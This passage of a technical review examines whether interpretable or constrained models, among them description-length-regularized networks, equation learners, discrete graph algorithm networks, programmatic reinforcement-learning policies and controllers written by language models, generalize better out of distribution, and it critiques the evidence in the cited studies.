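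They then compared the lowest loss near each network. With a weak L1 penalty, it was 250 near the hand-built network and 16.7 near the trained one, so minimizing this loss would lead to the flawed trained network. The hand-built network uses weights such as 127 and 254 to keep its counter stable, and L1 and L2 penalize large weights heavily. With description length instead, the hand-built network had the lower loss, at 3,920 compared with 5,880 for the trained one. A correct LSTM with small weights might still exist, because they could search only a small part of the possible weights.

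### Six languages

Abudy and colleagues tested whether training would keep a correct solution if it started with one. They used six languages, including aⁿbⁿ, balanced brackets, nested sums, and a small fragment of English with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep". For each language, they built a near-perfect network by hand or took one from an earlier search. They put it into the starting population of a genetic algorithm and ran the search with a description-length penalty, an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty, or no penalty. The version with no penalty still limited networks to three times the length of the starting network.

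They scored the final networks by how many more bits per string they needed on test data than the theoretical minimum. These are the gaps for three of the languages, in percent:

| Language | What the search could change | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | structure and weights | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| aⁿbⁿ | weights only | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
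| One kind of bracket | structure and weights | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| One kind of bracket | weights only | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Toy-English | structure and weights | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |
| Toy-English | weights only | 0.8 | 12.7 | 39.3 | 38.4 |

When the search could change the network's structure, description length had the smallest gap on every language. On the counting tasks, most of this advantage disappeared once the structure was fixed. L1 and L2 penalize only the size of weights, so much of their gap on these tasks probably came from networks that grew extra parts. On Toy-English, fixing the structure didn't help L1 or L2.

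In a third experiment, Abudy and colleagues started gradient descent from correct weights on three of the counting tasks. Training made the networks slightly worse, both with no penalty and with each penalty that gradient descent could use. The researchers could not test description length in this experiment, and they tried L1 and L2 at only one strength. They list only one random seed for the whole study.

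These gaps are weaker evidence about how networks handle longer strings than they seem. The Toy-English test only has strings of up to 20 symbols, although training strings could have up to 200. The aⁿbⁿ test includes strings with 1,000 more a's than any in training, but it weights each string by its probability, so strings with more than 20 a's together get less than a thousandth of the total weight. The gaps mostly measure whether a network has overfitted the accidental frequencies in its training sample. The proofs and the LSTM that fails at 73 are better evidence about length.

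Minimizing description length did not always preserve the correct network either. With two kinds of bracket, the search shortened the network from 579 bits to 327, while the training data took about nine more bits to encode. This reduced the total description length but left a 2% gap on the test. On Toy-English, the search cut the network from 870 bits to 414. The smaller network fitted the training data slightly better but gave zero probability to a symbol that occurs in the test strings. Such failures can happen under the previous section's theory when there are too few training examples.

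### Learning an equation

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. *Extrapolation and learning equations* (Martius and Lampert, 2016) does this with a neural network called an equation learner. Its units compute sines, cosines and products as well as the more usual functions. An L1 penalty removes most of the connections, and people can read what is left as a formula. Near the end of training, Martius and Lampert turn off the penalty so that it doesn't distort the remaining coefficients, but they hold the removed connections at zero.

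The simplest test of the equation learner used a pendulum. The equation learner and a standard network were trained on angles and speeds between −2 and 2, then tested on values up to twice as large. Inside the training range, the equation learner had an average error of 0.010 and the standard network had 0.014, both close to the noise in the data. On the wider range, the equation learner's error rose to 0.016 and the standard network's to 0.364.

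The equation learner had found the right formulas. One output was the negative sine of the angle, and the other was 0.103 times the speed. The exact coefficient is 0.102, so the error at a speed of 4 is about 0.004. A correct formula extrapolates because the pendulum obeys the same law outside the training range, so the only errors are small ones from the coefficients. The standard network had no sine function and had to approximate one with other curves. The training data did not determine how those curves would continue outside that range.

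*Estimating Calabi-Yau Hypersurface and Triangulation Counts with Equation Learners* (2018) similarly reports that an equation learner extrapolated significantly better than a standard network when predicting counts of geometric objects from string theory. The standard network's predictions were too low outside its training range, and increasingly so further out.

### When the formula is wrong

Martius and Lampert also tried the formula

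y = ⅓((1 + x₂) sin(πx₁) + x₂x₃x₄).

In nine of ten runs, the equation learner found a different formula, which used a cosine. It fitted the training range as well as the noise allowed, but further out its error was 0.35, not much better than the standard network's 0.40. A formula returns a definite number for any input, so the output gave no sign that the formula was wrong. After the researchers removed the cosine from the available functions, the network found the correct formula and the error fell to 0.011. Both versions were equally readable, so the improvement came from knowing which function to leave out.

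The correct formula was also the simpler one here, so a preference for simplicity would have selected it if the search had found it. In another test, the simplest formula was wrong. It used five hidden units, while the true formula needs at least six. It still scored well because it closely matched the true formula for x₂ between −2 and 2, and the test covered only that range.

If the available functions cannot express the law, a readable model can do worse than a standard network. The equations for a pendulum on a moving cart include division, which the first equation learner lacked. Just outside the training range, its error was 0.062, against 0.018 for the standard network. Further out, both did about equally badly, with errors of 0.180 for the equation learner and 0.195 for the standard network.

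Sahoo, Lampert and Martius (2018), in *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control*, added division to the equation learner. On the cart and pendulum, its median error outside the training range fell to 0.06, compared with 0.18 for a standard network. But one run in ten had an error of 4.20, compared with 0.96 for always predicting zero. The standard network's runs were all between 0.18 and 0.19.

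Data from outside the training range also helped the equation learner extrapolate. To choose among more than a hundred candidate formulas, Sahoo and colleagues often needed about 40 labelled points from the test range. On one randomly generated formula, these points cut the median error from 0.27 to 0.02. The standard networks got the same 40 points for choosing among their candidates, but their error only fell from 1.60 to 1.54, so the points clearly weren't enough for a model with no correct formula among its candidates. Once the 40 points were available, preferring sparse formulas made the choice worse. The equation learner also trained on unlabelled inputs from the expected test range, with a penalty for very large outputs there.

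Many real systems have no short exact formula. The X-ray energies of chemical elements, for example, depend on interactions among many electrons, and no closed formula exists for them. Martius and Lampert predicted these energies from atomic number, training on elements up to number 91 and testing on 92 to 100. The equation learner did better than a standard neural network, but about the same as support vector regression, which does not look for a readable formula. On the pendulum, support vector regression had been far behind the equation learner, with an error of 0.18.

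### From a network to an equation

Searching for formulas with many variables takes a long time because the possible combinations multiply. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) first train a graph network on a system of particles. One part of the network computes a list of numbers, called a message, for each pair of particles. Another adds up the messages for a particle and predicts its acceleration. The researchers then search for a formula for each part separately. If each part has a billion candidate formulas, a joint search covers 10¹⁸ combinations, while two separate searches cover two billion candidates.

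An L1 penalty on the messages makes most of their entries close to zero. For particles connected by springs, the remaining entries matched combinations of the true forces almost perfectly, with an R² of 1.00, compared with 0.03 without the penalty. For electrically charged particles, the R² stayed near zero under the same penalty, so the penalty did not always make the messages readable.

Cranmer and colleagues replaced the parts of a graph network with formulas extracted from it, then refit the constants to the data. The result makes its own predictions, so it is a constrained model, not a post-hoc explanation. In a dark matter simulation where the exact formula was unknown, they found a new formula for the concentration of dark matter at a given place. The extracted formulas generalized better to out-of-distribution data than the graph network. This suggests that a network can help find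 a good formula even if it generalizes worse than that formula.

### Telling a right formula from a wrong one

Newer benchmarks include both successes and failures. *L2G-SR* (2026) uses a language model to guide the search for formulas. In its OOD tests, one published baseline had a normalized error of 0.0007 on materials problems and 6,550 on physics problems, on a scale where always predicting the average scores about 1. The paper's own method did better than this baseline in every subject. In one set of tests, on oscillating systems, the scores exclude the 500 of 10,000 predictions with the largest relative errors. This makes the averages more stable, but it also removes the points where a wrong formula is most likely to give very large errors.

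A readable formula can fit the training data well and still have the wrong form. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) uses a cooling object as an example. A polynomial fitted to the first 35 minutes was accurate over that period but later predicted temperatures below that of the room. A formula found by PySR, a symbolic regression program, extrapolated better. The true law has an exponential that levels off at room temperature. Both formulas are readable, so the difference came from their form.

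Some formulas are hardly readable. *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression* (2025) lists the formulas that several programs returned for the same problems. For one problem, PySR returned a fraction whose denominator has the form sinh(sinh(cosh(exp(sinh(…))))), while another program returned √|x₁| − x₁².

Test data often can't distinguish between such candidates. *Exhaustive Canonical Skeletons Generation* (2026) criticizes a common benchmark for using narrow ranges. In its version of Newton's law of gravity, the coordinates of one body lie between 3 and 4 and those of the other between 1 and 2, so the distance between them is always about 1.7 to 5.2. The data therefore give little idea of what happens when the bodies are very close or very far apart.

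A wider range doesn't always solve this. Kahlmeyer and colleagues point out that, with some noise, x² and x² + log x are practically the same for large x. At x = 100, they differ by less than 0.05%. The researchers therefore prefer to test whether a program recovers the exact known formula. *Complex Equation Learner* (2026) instead uses low error outside the training range as a sign that the formula is right, because equivalent formulas can be hard to recognize as such. These tests require either the true formula or data from outside the training range, and a scientist working on a new problem may have neither.

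### Algorithms with a finite number of states

Some neural networks learn a single step of a procedure, such as breadth-first search, and repeat it as many times as needed. Breadth-first search starts at one node of a graph (a set of points joined by edges), reaches all of its neighbours in the first step, then their neighbours, and so on. If each step introduces a small error and passes it on, the errors can grow over the extra steps that a larger graph requires.

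In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) allow each node and edge only a small, fixed set of states, such as "reached" and "not reached". After every step, the network picks one state for each and discards everything else. A value that should be 1 but comes out as 1.02 becomes the nearest state, so small errors don't carry over to the next step, although a wrong choice of state would.

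They also use hard attention. With ordinary attention, a node takes a weighted average over its neighbours, and the weight on the important one shrinks as the number of neighbours grows. If one neighbour scores 3 points higher than each of the others, it gets 57% of the weight among 16 neighbours but only about 1% among 1,600. Hard attention uses only the highest-scoring neighbour's message, so extra neighbours cannot dilute it.

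Rounding numbers such as edge lengths to a few states would lose information, so Rodionov and Prokhorenkova keep them separate. The network can use these numbers to break ties between neighbours, but it can change them only through a few exact operations, such as adding one to another.

A model with discrete states was trained on graphs with at most 16 nodes and tested on graphs with up to 1,600. It got every test graph completely right on all six algorithms, averaged over five random seeds. At the largest size, the better of two standard graph networks found the right breadth-first search answer for 98.5% of nodes but got no graph entirely right. Without the discrete states, the model did no better than the standard networks.

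Rodionov and Prokhorenkova could prove their trained models correct because, as with aⁿbⁿ, there were few parts to check. Each node receives one message and has a few possible states, so they checked every combination. They confirmed that each step matches the algorithm, which guarantees a correct answer on a graph of any size.

The model needed a lot of supervision. In training it received hints, which are the correct states of every node after every step, and each new step started from those states, so somebody already had to know the algorithm. Without hints, when trained on breadth-first search from the final answers alone, the model never reached a perfect validation score. A version with k node states learned a readable rule, mostly using the states to label nodes by their distance from the start, but the rule failed on larger graphs, where distances exceeded k.

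An ordinary network can reproduce every hint in training and still fail on deeper graphs. In *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) trained a model that records which nodes it has reached and also carries a continuous hidden state. Almost all the training graphs were at most five steps deep. In six of 23 training runs, the model reproduced every hint on all 6,000 training graphs, but on deep graphs with many edges it marked nodes as reached before the search could have reached them. Resetting the hidden state to zero every four steps, while keeping the record of reached nodes, fixed five of those six models.

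The errors started when one of the inputs, a node's number of neighbours, was at the high end of its training range or beyond. Breadth-first search doesn't need this input. When the researchers trained without it, all 23 runs were perfect on the deep graphs, even though the hidden state was still continuous. Keeping the input and removing the hidden state also fixed the deep graphs, but on random graphs with 800 nodes that model was right on only 69% of nodes, while the model without the neighbour count was right on all of them. So removing an unnecessary input can fix errors that a more discrete model would still make.

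Discrete states also limit what a model can compute. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's model cannot average the values of all of a node's neighbours in one step, which an ordinary attention network does easily.

### A soft constraint from physics

The particle-jet study from the first section, *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity*, uses a much looser constraint. It is based on Lorentz symmetry, the principle that the laws of physics do not depend on how fast an observer is moving. During training, the study recalculates each jet of particles as a moving observer would measure it, and penalizes the model if its outputs for the original and recalculated jets differ. The penalty is soft, meaning it discourages differences without ruling them out, because real detectors do not respect the symmetry exactly.

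The study measures how often a model ranks a random boson jet above a random gluon jet, where 0.5 is chance. These are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations:

| Test | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| W bosons (ID) | 0.9875 ± 0.0005 | 0.9850 ± 0.0002 |
| Z bosons (near shift) | 0.9364 ± 0.0025 | 0.9429 ± 0.0078 |
| Top quarks in place of bosons (far shift) | 0.4177 ± 0.0495 | 0.5323 ± 0.0124 |

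The gain on Z bosons is smaller than the variation between runs. The gain on top quarks is larger, but the constrained model is still only just above chance, with 54% accuracy. The unconstrained model's ranking would score about 0.58 if reversed, so the model did respond to a difference between top quarks and gluons, but in the wrong direction. The penalty seems to have weakened a misleading rule without replacing it with a good one.

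The constrained model also received more information in training, because only it processed transformed copies of the jets. Training an unconstrained model on the same copies with their labels would show how much of the gain came from the penalty.

It is also doubtful that the constrained model is interpretable. Both models are transformers with about 1.26 million parameters. The study calls the constrained one simpler because its loss changes more gradually when the weights change, and because a smaller network can copy its outputs more accurately. But that smaller network has nearly 490,000 parameters. A physicist knows from the penalty roughly how the output should respond to one kind of change in the input, but still can't follow how the model distinguishes a boson from a gluon.

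## Do policies written as programs generalize better than neural ones?

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and adjusts its policy to get more reward. The policy is usually a neural network, but it can also be a short program in a language designed for the task. Between 2018 and 2021, several groups reported that such programs kept working in new environments where neural policies failed. A 2025 re-examination found that neural policies could often do as well when given the same limited inputs as the programs or trained with a different reward.

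### A short racing program

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to drive in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. An agent gets readings from 29 sensors and sets the steering and the acceleration. One of the programs they found controls the acceleration with only two sensors: TrackPos, the car's position across the track, and RPM, the engine speed. Slightly rearranged, the program is:

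if −0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001, then target = 0.44, otherwise target = 0.40

acceleration = 3.97 × (target − RPM) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five values of target − RPM) + 48.79 × (previous RPM − current RPM)

The second line is a PID controller, which engineers use to hold a quantity near a target. Its terms depend on how far the engine speed is from the target now, how far it has been over the last five readings, and how much it has just changed. If the engine speed has stayed at 0.42, the output in the exact middle of the track is about 0.08, and the car speeds up slightly. Anywhere else, the target is lower, so the output is about −0.08 and the car slows slightly. If the engine speed has just risen from 0.41 to 0.42, the last term subtracts another 0.49, so the program reacts most strongly to sudden changes.

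TrackPos runs from −1 at one edge of the track to 1 at the other, so the middle band is only a thousandth of the track's width. The car presumably spends little time there, and the program mostly holds the engine near a constant speed. When Verma and colleagues banned if-statements, the best program lapped the easier training track in 61.60 seconds instead of 61.56. On the harder track, it took 2:45 instead of 2:39.

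The language allows constants, sensor readings, arithmetic, sums over recent readings and if-statements. Even this small language has far too many programs to search, so the researchers wrote a template that limits programs to PID controllers and conditions for switching between them. The search fills in the constants and the conditions. Without the template, twelve hours of searching found no program that could complete a lap. The idea of using PID control therefore came from the researchers, not from the training data.

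### How the search works

A small change to a program can change its reward abruptly, which makes it hard to improve step by step. The 2018 method, NDPS (Neurally Directed Program Search), gets around this by first training a neural policy and then searching for a program that imitates it. NDPS records the network's actions over a lap, tries many forms of program, and tunes the constants in each to match those actions. The best program then drives a lap. It may reach situations the network never did, so NDPS adds what the network would do in them to the data and searches again, until the reward stops improving. Without a network to imitate, the search found a program that took twice as long per lap on the easier track, and none that could finish a race on the harder one.

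A neural policy may also drive in ways that no short program can copy. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) introduced PROPEL, a method that keeps the neural policy closer to a program. It starts from a program and trains a network to add a correction to the program's output. It then finds a new program that imitates the corrected policy, and repeats the cycle.

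*Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduces LEAPS, a system that generates programs for Karel, a simulated robot on a grid. Karel can move, turn left or right, and pick up or put down a marker. The programs can use loops and if-statements, with tests such as whether the cell ahead is clear. LEAPS first trains a network to turn random programs into lists of numbers and back again, so that programs with similar behaviour get similar numbers. To solve a task, it turns many lists into programs, runs them, and then tries more lists close to the lists whose programs did best.

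*Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize* (Inala, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) uses state machines as policies. A state machine is always in one of a few modes, each with its own action, and it switches modes when the sensor readings meet a condition. The main example is a car leaving a tight parking space. In the first mode, the car drives forward and to the left until it is within 0.31 units of the car in front. In the second, it reverses to the right until it is within 0.33 units of the car behind, then returns to the first mode. Once the car is far enough out of the space, a third mode straightens it. A tighter space only requires repeating the first two modes more times.

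Inala and colleagues found this machine by first using a model of the car's motion to calculate a good series of manoeuvres for each of several starting positions. They then fitted a state machine to these manoeuvres, recalculated the manoeuvres to stay closer to what the machine could do, and repeated both steps.

### The original results

On the race tracks used for training, the neural policy was faster than the programs from NDPS, with lap times of 0:54 and 1:50 compared with 1:02 and 2:39. But the programs completed all four new tracks of comparable difficulty, while the neural policy crashed on every one after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres.

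The programs also drove farther than the neural policies when sensors were faulty. Verma and colleagues (2018) blocked readings from TrackPos and RPM, the two sensors the programs depended on most. When the chance of blocking was 50%, the programs drove about 2.0 and 1.5 kilometres on the two training tracks before crashing, while the neural policies drove 21 and 71 metres.

Trivedi and colleagues trained policies on 8×8 or 12×12 grids and tested them on 100×100 grids. The LEAPS programs for climbing stairs and escaping a maze scored a perfect 1.00 at both sizes, while the neural policies scored close to zero on the large grids. The standard score on these tasks is an average over ten random starting grids, according to *Hierarchical Programmatic Reinforcement Learning via Learning to Compose Programs* (2023). In the parking task, Inala and colleagues reported that state machines, unlike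 neural policies, handled tighter spaces than any in training.

### Racing with a more cautious reward

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, reexamined all three tasks. They suspected that the racing programs transferred to new tracks because they drove slowly, not because they were programs. An agent that learns to take every bend of one track at full speed will probably crash at a sharper bend on another track.

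To test this, they changed the reward for the neural policy. At each moment, the reward is

speed × (β cos θ − |sin θ| − |d|),

where θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the car's distance from the middle. The original reward has β = 1, and the cautious one has β = 0.5.

The cautious reward discourages speed indirectly, by reducing the range of situations in which going faster earns more reward. For a car pointing straight along the track, speed adds to the reward only while |d| is less than β. If d has the same scale as TrackPos, this covers the whole track under the original reward (β = 1) but only the middle half under the cautious one (β = 0.5). For a car in the middle of the track, speed stops adding to the reward at an angle of 45° with the original reward and about 27° with the cautious one. An agent trained with the cautious reward therefore learns to stay central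 and well aligned, as well as to slow down.

These are the lap times, with the share of the trained agents that finished each new track:

| Track | Program | Neural, original reward | Neural, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
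| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (100%) |

The percentages leave out agents that never learned to finish their training track. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 agents on G-Track-1, each from a different random start (a "seed"), and 13 learned to finish it. Ten of those finished G-Track-2 and nine finished E-Road, about a third of all 30. Only four of the 15 agents trained on Aalborg learned to finish it, and all four also finished both new tracks.

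Leaving out the agents that failed to learn their training track is reasonable when the question is whether a learned skill transfers. The original neural policies had all learned their tracks too, and none transferred. A user could also discard the failed agents without testing them on a new track, but could not tell from G-Track-1 which of the 13 remaining agents would crash elsewhere. The perfect result for Aalborg comes from only four agents, and four out of four would happen one time in 16 even if the true rate were 50%.

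Judging by the lap times, slow driving doesn't fully explain which agents transferred to new tracks. On G-Track-1, the cautious neural agents were slower than the programs, yet several of them crashed on the new tracks and none of the programs did, so driving slowly wasn't enough to guarantee transfer. On Aalborg, the cautious neural agents were faster than the programs and none of them crashed, so driving as slowly as the programs wasn't necessary either.

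It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the reward. Rajabpour and colleagues took their β = 1 figures from the 2018 paper, which tested three agents, rather than retraining those agents with their own setup. Their setup includes a small L1 penalty on the weights and may differ from the old one in other ways. Training with β = 1 and β = 0.5 under otherwise identical settings would show the effect of the reward alone.

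Still, these results refute the claim that neural policies can't transfer between these tracks. They don't affect the sensor result, because Rajabpour and colleagues did not repeat that test.

### Larger grids

The LEAPS paper used two main kinds of neural policy. A convolutional network, the usual type for images, received the whole grid. An LSTM, which can retain information from earlier readings, received only what Karel's sensors detect nearby. Rajabpour and colleagues added a small, fully connected network that received the nearby readings and the agent's last action.

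The last action gives the network a very simple memory. On a staircase, for example, the nearby cells can look the same going up and going down, so without that memory an agent can't tell which way it is moving.

Each entry gives the average score on the small grids used for training, then on 100×100 grids:

| Task | LEAPS program | Convolutional network | LSTM | Small network with last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
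| StairClimber | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 0.13 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 0.63 → 0.15 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 0.36 → 0.37 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

The small network matched or beat the programs on every enlarged task. In TopOff and Harvester, the programs failed to generalize even though their language has loops. In TopOff, Karel has to add a marker to every cell in the bottom row that already has one. The training grids had three such markers on average, and Trivedi and colleagues report that LEAPS produced a program that does this exactly three times. In Harvester, Karel has to collect a marker from every cell, and the program was a fixed list of actions with no loop. Being readable did not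 prevent these programs from failing on a larger grid, though anyone who reads them can tell that they will.

No agent did well on the enlarged Harvester task, although Rajabpour and colleagues also set a tight step limit, allowing 10,000 steps on a grid with about 10,000 markers. If picking up a marker counts as a step, an agent that alternates between picking up and moving can collect only about half of them. The network's score of 0.04 is still far below that.

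Rajabpour and colleagues attribute the success on the other tasks to combining fewer inputs with a simpler network. Karel's sensors give four yes/no readings, and there are five possible last actions, so the small network has only about 80 different inputs. A larger grid adds no new inputs, so the agent only has to apply the same rule for longer, whereas the convolutional network receives a picture unlike any in its training. The small network's whole policy would fit in a table with 80 rows, so it is arguably about as easy to inspect as a program.

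Limiting the inputs was not enough by itself. The LSTM had the same nearby readings and often failed on the small grids too, presumably because it was harder to train. The small network may also have benefited from tuning. Rajabpour and colleagues searched 216 combinations of settings for it, although they chose among them by reward on the small grids, not by performance on the large ones. Its training examples may have helped too, since for StairClimber, TopOff and FourCorner they included every possible placement of the agent and the goal. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of the inputs from those of the network, the tuning and the training examples.

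### Tighter parking spaces

In the parking task, the space between the two parked cars was 12.0 to 13.5 units in training and 11.0 to 12.0 in testing. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines and 15 neural policies, and tested each on 100 starting positions per setting.

| | State machines | Neural policies |
|---|---|---|
| Average success, training spaces | 26% | 86% |
| Average success, tighter spaces | 16% | 18% |
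| Solved all 100 training positions | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Solved all 100 tighter positions | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |

The neural policies did slightly better on average in the tighter spaces. The state machines lost much less of their original performance, but they had performed worse to begin with. The only two agents that solved every test position were both state machines. That alone is weak evidence, because if two perfect scores were assigned at random among the 45 agents, both would go to state machines 44% of the time.

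The state machines look better if you count only the agents that fully solved the training task, as in the racing experiment. Both of the state machines that did so apparently solved the tighter spaces too, while none of the six neural policies did. That split would occur by chance about one time in 28. A user who can train many agents and keep only those that fully solve the training task might therefore prefer state machines. With a single attempt, a neural policy would do slightly better, though either would probably fail.

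The two methods also started from different information. The search for state machines used a model of how the car moves, while the neural policies learned by trial and error from a reward that Rajabpour and colleagues had to design because the original task had none suited to reinforcement learning.

### Would better programs generalize worse?

The racing programs earned less reward on the training tracks than the original neural policy did. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that this is why the programs generalized, and that NDPS and PROPEL would stop producing programs that transfer if the two methods could optimize programs better. If they are right, the better generalization would come from a weak search, and researchers could also get it by training a neural network less aggressively.

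Better ways to optimize programs now exist. One earlier method uses gradient descent to train a blend of many possible programs, then keeps only the most likely one. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, show that this last step can greatly reduce the reward. In a maze task with a simulated four-legged robot, the blend earned an average reward of 363, but the program extracted from it earned −506, and further training raised this only to −224. Their method gradually pushes the blend towards a single program during training, and its final program earned 220. On a task that involves finding a key and opening a door, their method scored 0.95, close to a neural policy's 0.97.

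Hu and colleagues compare the methods by their reward on the training tasks, so their results don't test the conjecture. They warn that a short program can fail outside its training distribution and that people may trust it too much because they can read it. Researchers could test the conjecture by optimizing several programs for the same track to different degrees, keeping the template and sensors the same, and checking whether the faster ones crash more often on new tracks.

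### A maze that needs a better memory

Despite their results, Rajabpour and colleagues think that programs do generalize better than neural networks. In their view, the usual benchmarks don't show this because a simple network can solve them. They propose tasks that need data structures networks struggle to learn, such as a queue (a list from which the program always takes the oldest item).

In Karel's original maze, there is always a wall beside the robot, so following the right-hand wall leads to the exit. That strategy doesn't work in the sparse maze, which has wide corridors, and an agent that detects only nearby cells has to remember where it has been.

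The neural policy, a recurrent network similar to an LSTM, scored 0.09 on the 20×20 training mazes and 0.11 on 100×100 mazes, averaged over 30 seeds. To find a program, Rajabpour and colleagues used FunSearch, which scores programs proposed by a language model and has the model try to improve on the best. After 21 rounds, it produced breadth-first search, which explores a graph in order of distance. This program scored 1.00 at both sizes, but the result comes from a single FunSearch run.

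The comparison doesn't show that programs generalize better, since the neural policy never learned the training mazes and so had nothing to generalize. The inputs were also very different. The language model was told how to read the full map of walls and the goal's position, and the program uses both. Breadth-first search jumps between distant cells, which a robot with only local sensors could not do without walking back and forth. The program avoids this by planning the whole route on the map before Karel moves. Following the paper's own advice on fair comparison would mean giving the neural policy the map too, or hiding it from the program.

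The language model also had a large head start. Breadth-first search is a textbook algorithm, and the model's instructions specified a policy that solves the maze "all the time, regardless of the initial configuration". The neural policy had to learn everything from a reward for reaching the goal.

### Programs written by language models

Language models can now write policies in ordinary programming languages instead of a special task language. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, had one write controllers for games and simulated robots. For Flappy Bird, where a bird must fly through gaps between pipes, the model received the positions, sizes and velocities of the objects. It wrote a Python program and revised it using a record of how the program had played, with 20 model calls in total. The best program survived to the 20,000-step limit. Finding it took about 21,000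 steps of play, while a neural policy needed two million to reach a similar level.

Ahmed and colleagues then changed the game's physics in eight ways and tested the best programs from three runs. All three programs, unchanged, survived to the limit under stronger gravity, drag that depends on speed, a rise in gravity partway through the game, and a narrower gap. Under the other four changes, there were five cases in which a program failed. Refitting only the program's numbers with feedback from the changed game restored full survival in three of these cases and improved the other two.

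New numbers could not adapt the program to reversed gravity, because its rules depended on the old relationship between a flap and gravity. The equations in the previous section had the same problem, since good constants could not make up for the wrong form.

The study compares the programs with a neural policy only on the original game, so it shows that these programs can handle changed physics, but not that they handle it better than a network would. A network might also recover if researchers retrained a few of its weights on the changed game.

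The results in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) are more mixed. A coding agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read the source code of an environment and wrote a policy for it. The finished program then received only the observations a neural policy would get.

In one task, the agent has to cross a grid without hitting moving obstacles. A program written for an 8×8 grid succeeded every time on that grid and 84% of the time on a 16×16 grid, but only 15% and 19% of the time on smaller grids with randomized layouts. This offers some support for the idea that a well-optimized program can be too specialized, although the program came from a very different method than the racing programs. The tests on new grids included no neural policy.

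Other tests changed how much the agent could observe. In four navigation tasks, programs written for a 7×7 view succeeded every time with that view, but at most 11% of the time with a 5×5 view or a view of the whole grid. Much of this drop occurred because the observations had a different size and the programs read them incorrectly. A neural network with a fixed input size couldn't have run on them.

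A set of combat tasks based on the game StarCraft avoids this problem, because the format stays the same when the units' range of sight changes. The programs were written for a range of 9. With a range of 15, they won at least 98% of their battles in all three scenarios. With a range of 5, their win rate fell from 100% to 93% in one scenario, 85% to 4% in another, and 100% to 6% in the third. Some of their rules depended on information about units that were now out of sight.

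The coding agent could often repair a program by rewriting it once, given the new environment's source code but no test runs. After this, the obstacle program succeeded every time on all three new grids. The StarCraft program that had dropped to 6% rose to 34%, but the one at 4% fell to 2%. In a scenario with 27 units against 30, a rewritten program won no battles. Even where rewriting worked, the original program had not generalized, and the gain came from the agent and its access to the new source code.

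### What the language model already knows

A neural network trained from scratch starts with little knowledge of games or physics. A language model has already learned about both from its training text, so if its programs generalize better, the reason could be that knowledge rather than the program form.

People supply some of the knowledge too. For Flappy Bird and several Atari games, Ahmed and colleagues advised the model to use relative distances and to act on where objects are going, not where they are. In one game of Pong, the model's controller moved the paddle towards the ball's current position and scored −8. The next version aimed for where the ball would be five steps later, corrected smaller errors in the paddle's position, and scored 18. The model had to work out how to apply the advice to Pong, but its instructions already contained the main idea. Rules based on relative distances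 and velocities are also more likely to keep working if gravity changes than rules based on fixed screen positions.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much a coding agent benefits from seeing the benchmarks' source code by withholding it. The agent still had a description of the task and could test its programs. Across 16 tasks, access to the code raised the average score in eight, lowered it in three and made no difference in five. Even without the code, the programs scored higher than a standard neural baseline in 15 of the 16 tasks, so most of their advantage must have come from the task description, the tests and what the model already knew. The model may also have seen the code in training, because the benchmarks are public.

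Access to the environment's source code mattered much more when the agent had to work from recordings and could not test anything. In a simulated kitchen with four jobs to do, and few recordings that showed all four being completed, programs written with the source code finished all four in 92% of episodes, compared with 3% for programs written without it. The source code defines exactly when each job counts as done, which the recordings don't make clear.

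In a set of tasks with written instructions, such as going to a red ball, the programs succeeded every time, even when the coding agent had no recordings to learn from. The agent worked out the policy from the rules of the environment, so it is hard to call this generalization from training data.

A policy written with knowledge of one environment's rules can also depend on those rules. In a task with four connected rooms, the source code guarantees exactly one opening in each inner wall. A program that used this fact could fill in walls it had not yet observed, and it needed 28.4 moves on average, compared with 34.4 for programs written without access to the source code. But if a wall had two openings, the program would wrongly treat one of them as solid. The slower programs would avoid this error because they map only what they have observed.

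A fairer comparison would give the neural policy the same knowledge as the program. In Ahmed and colleagues' work on simulated robots, a language model writes a list of features, such as the robot's posture or the difference between its legs, and a numerical search finds how strongly each feature should drive each motor. Researchers could give a neural network those features, train it until it reaches the same reward as the program, and then test both policies under changed physics.

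## Do sparse image networks cope better with shifted data?

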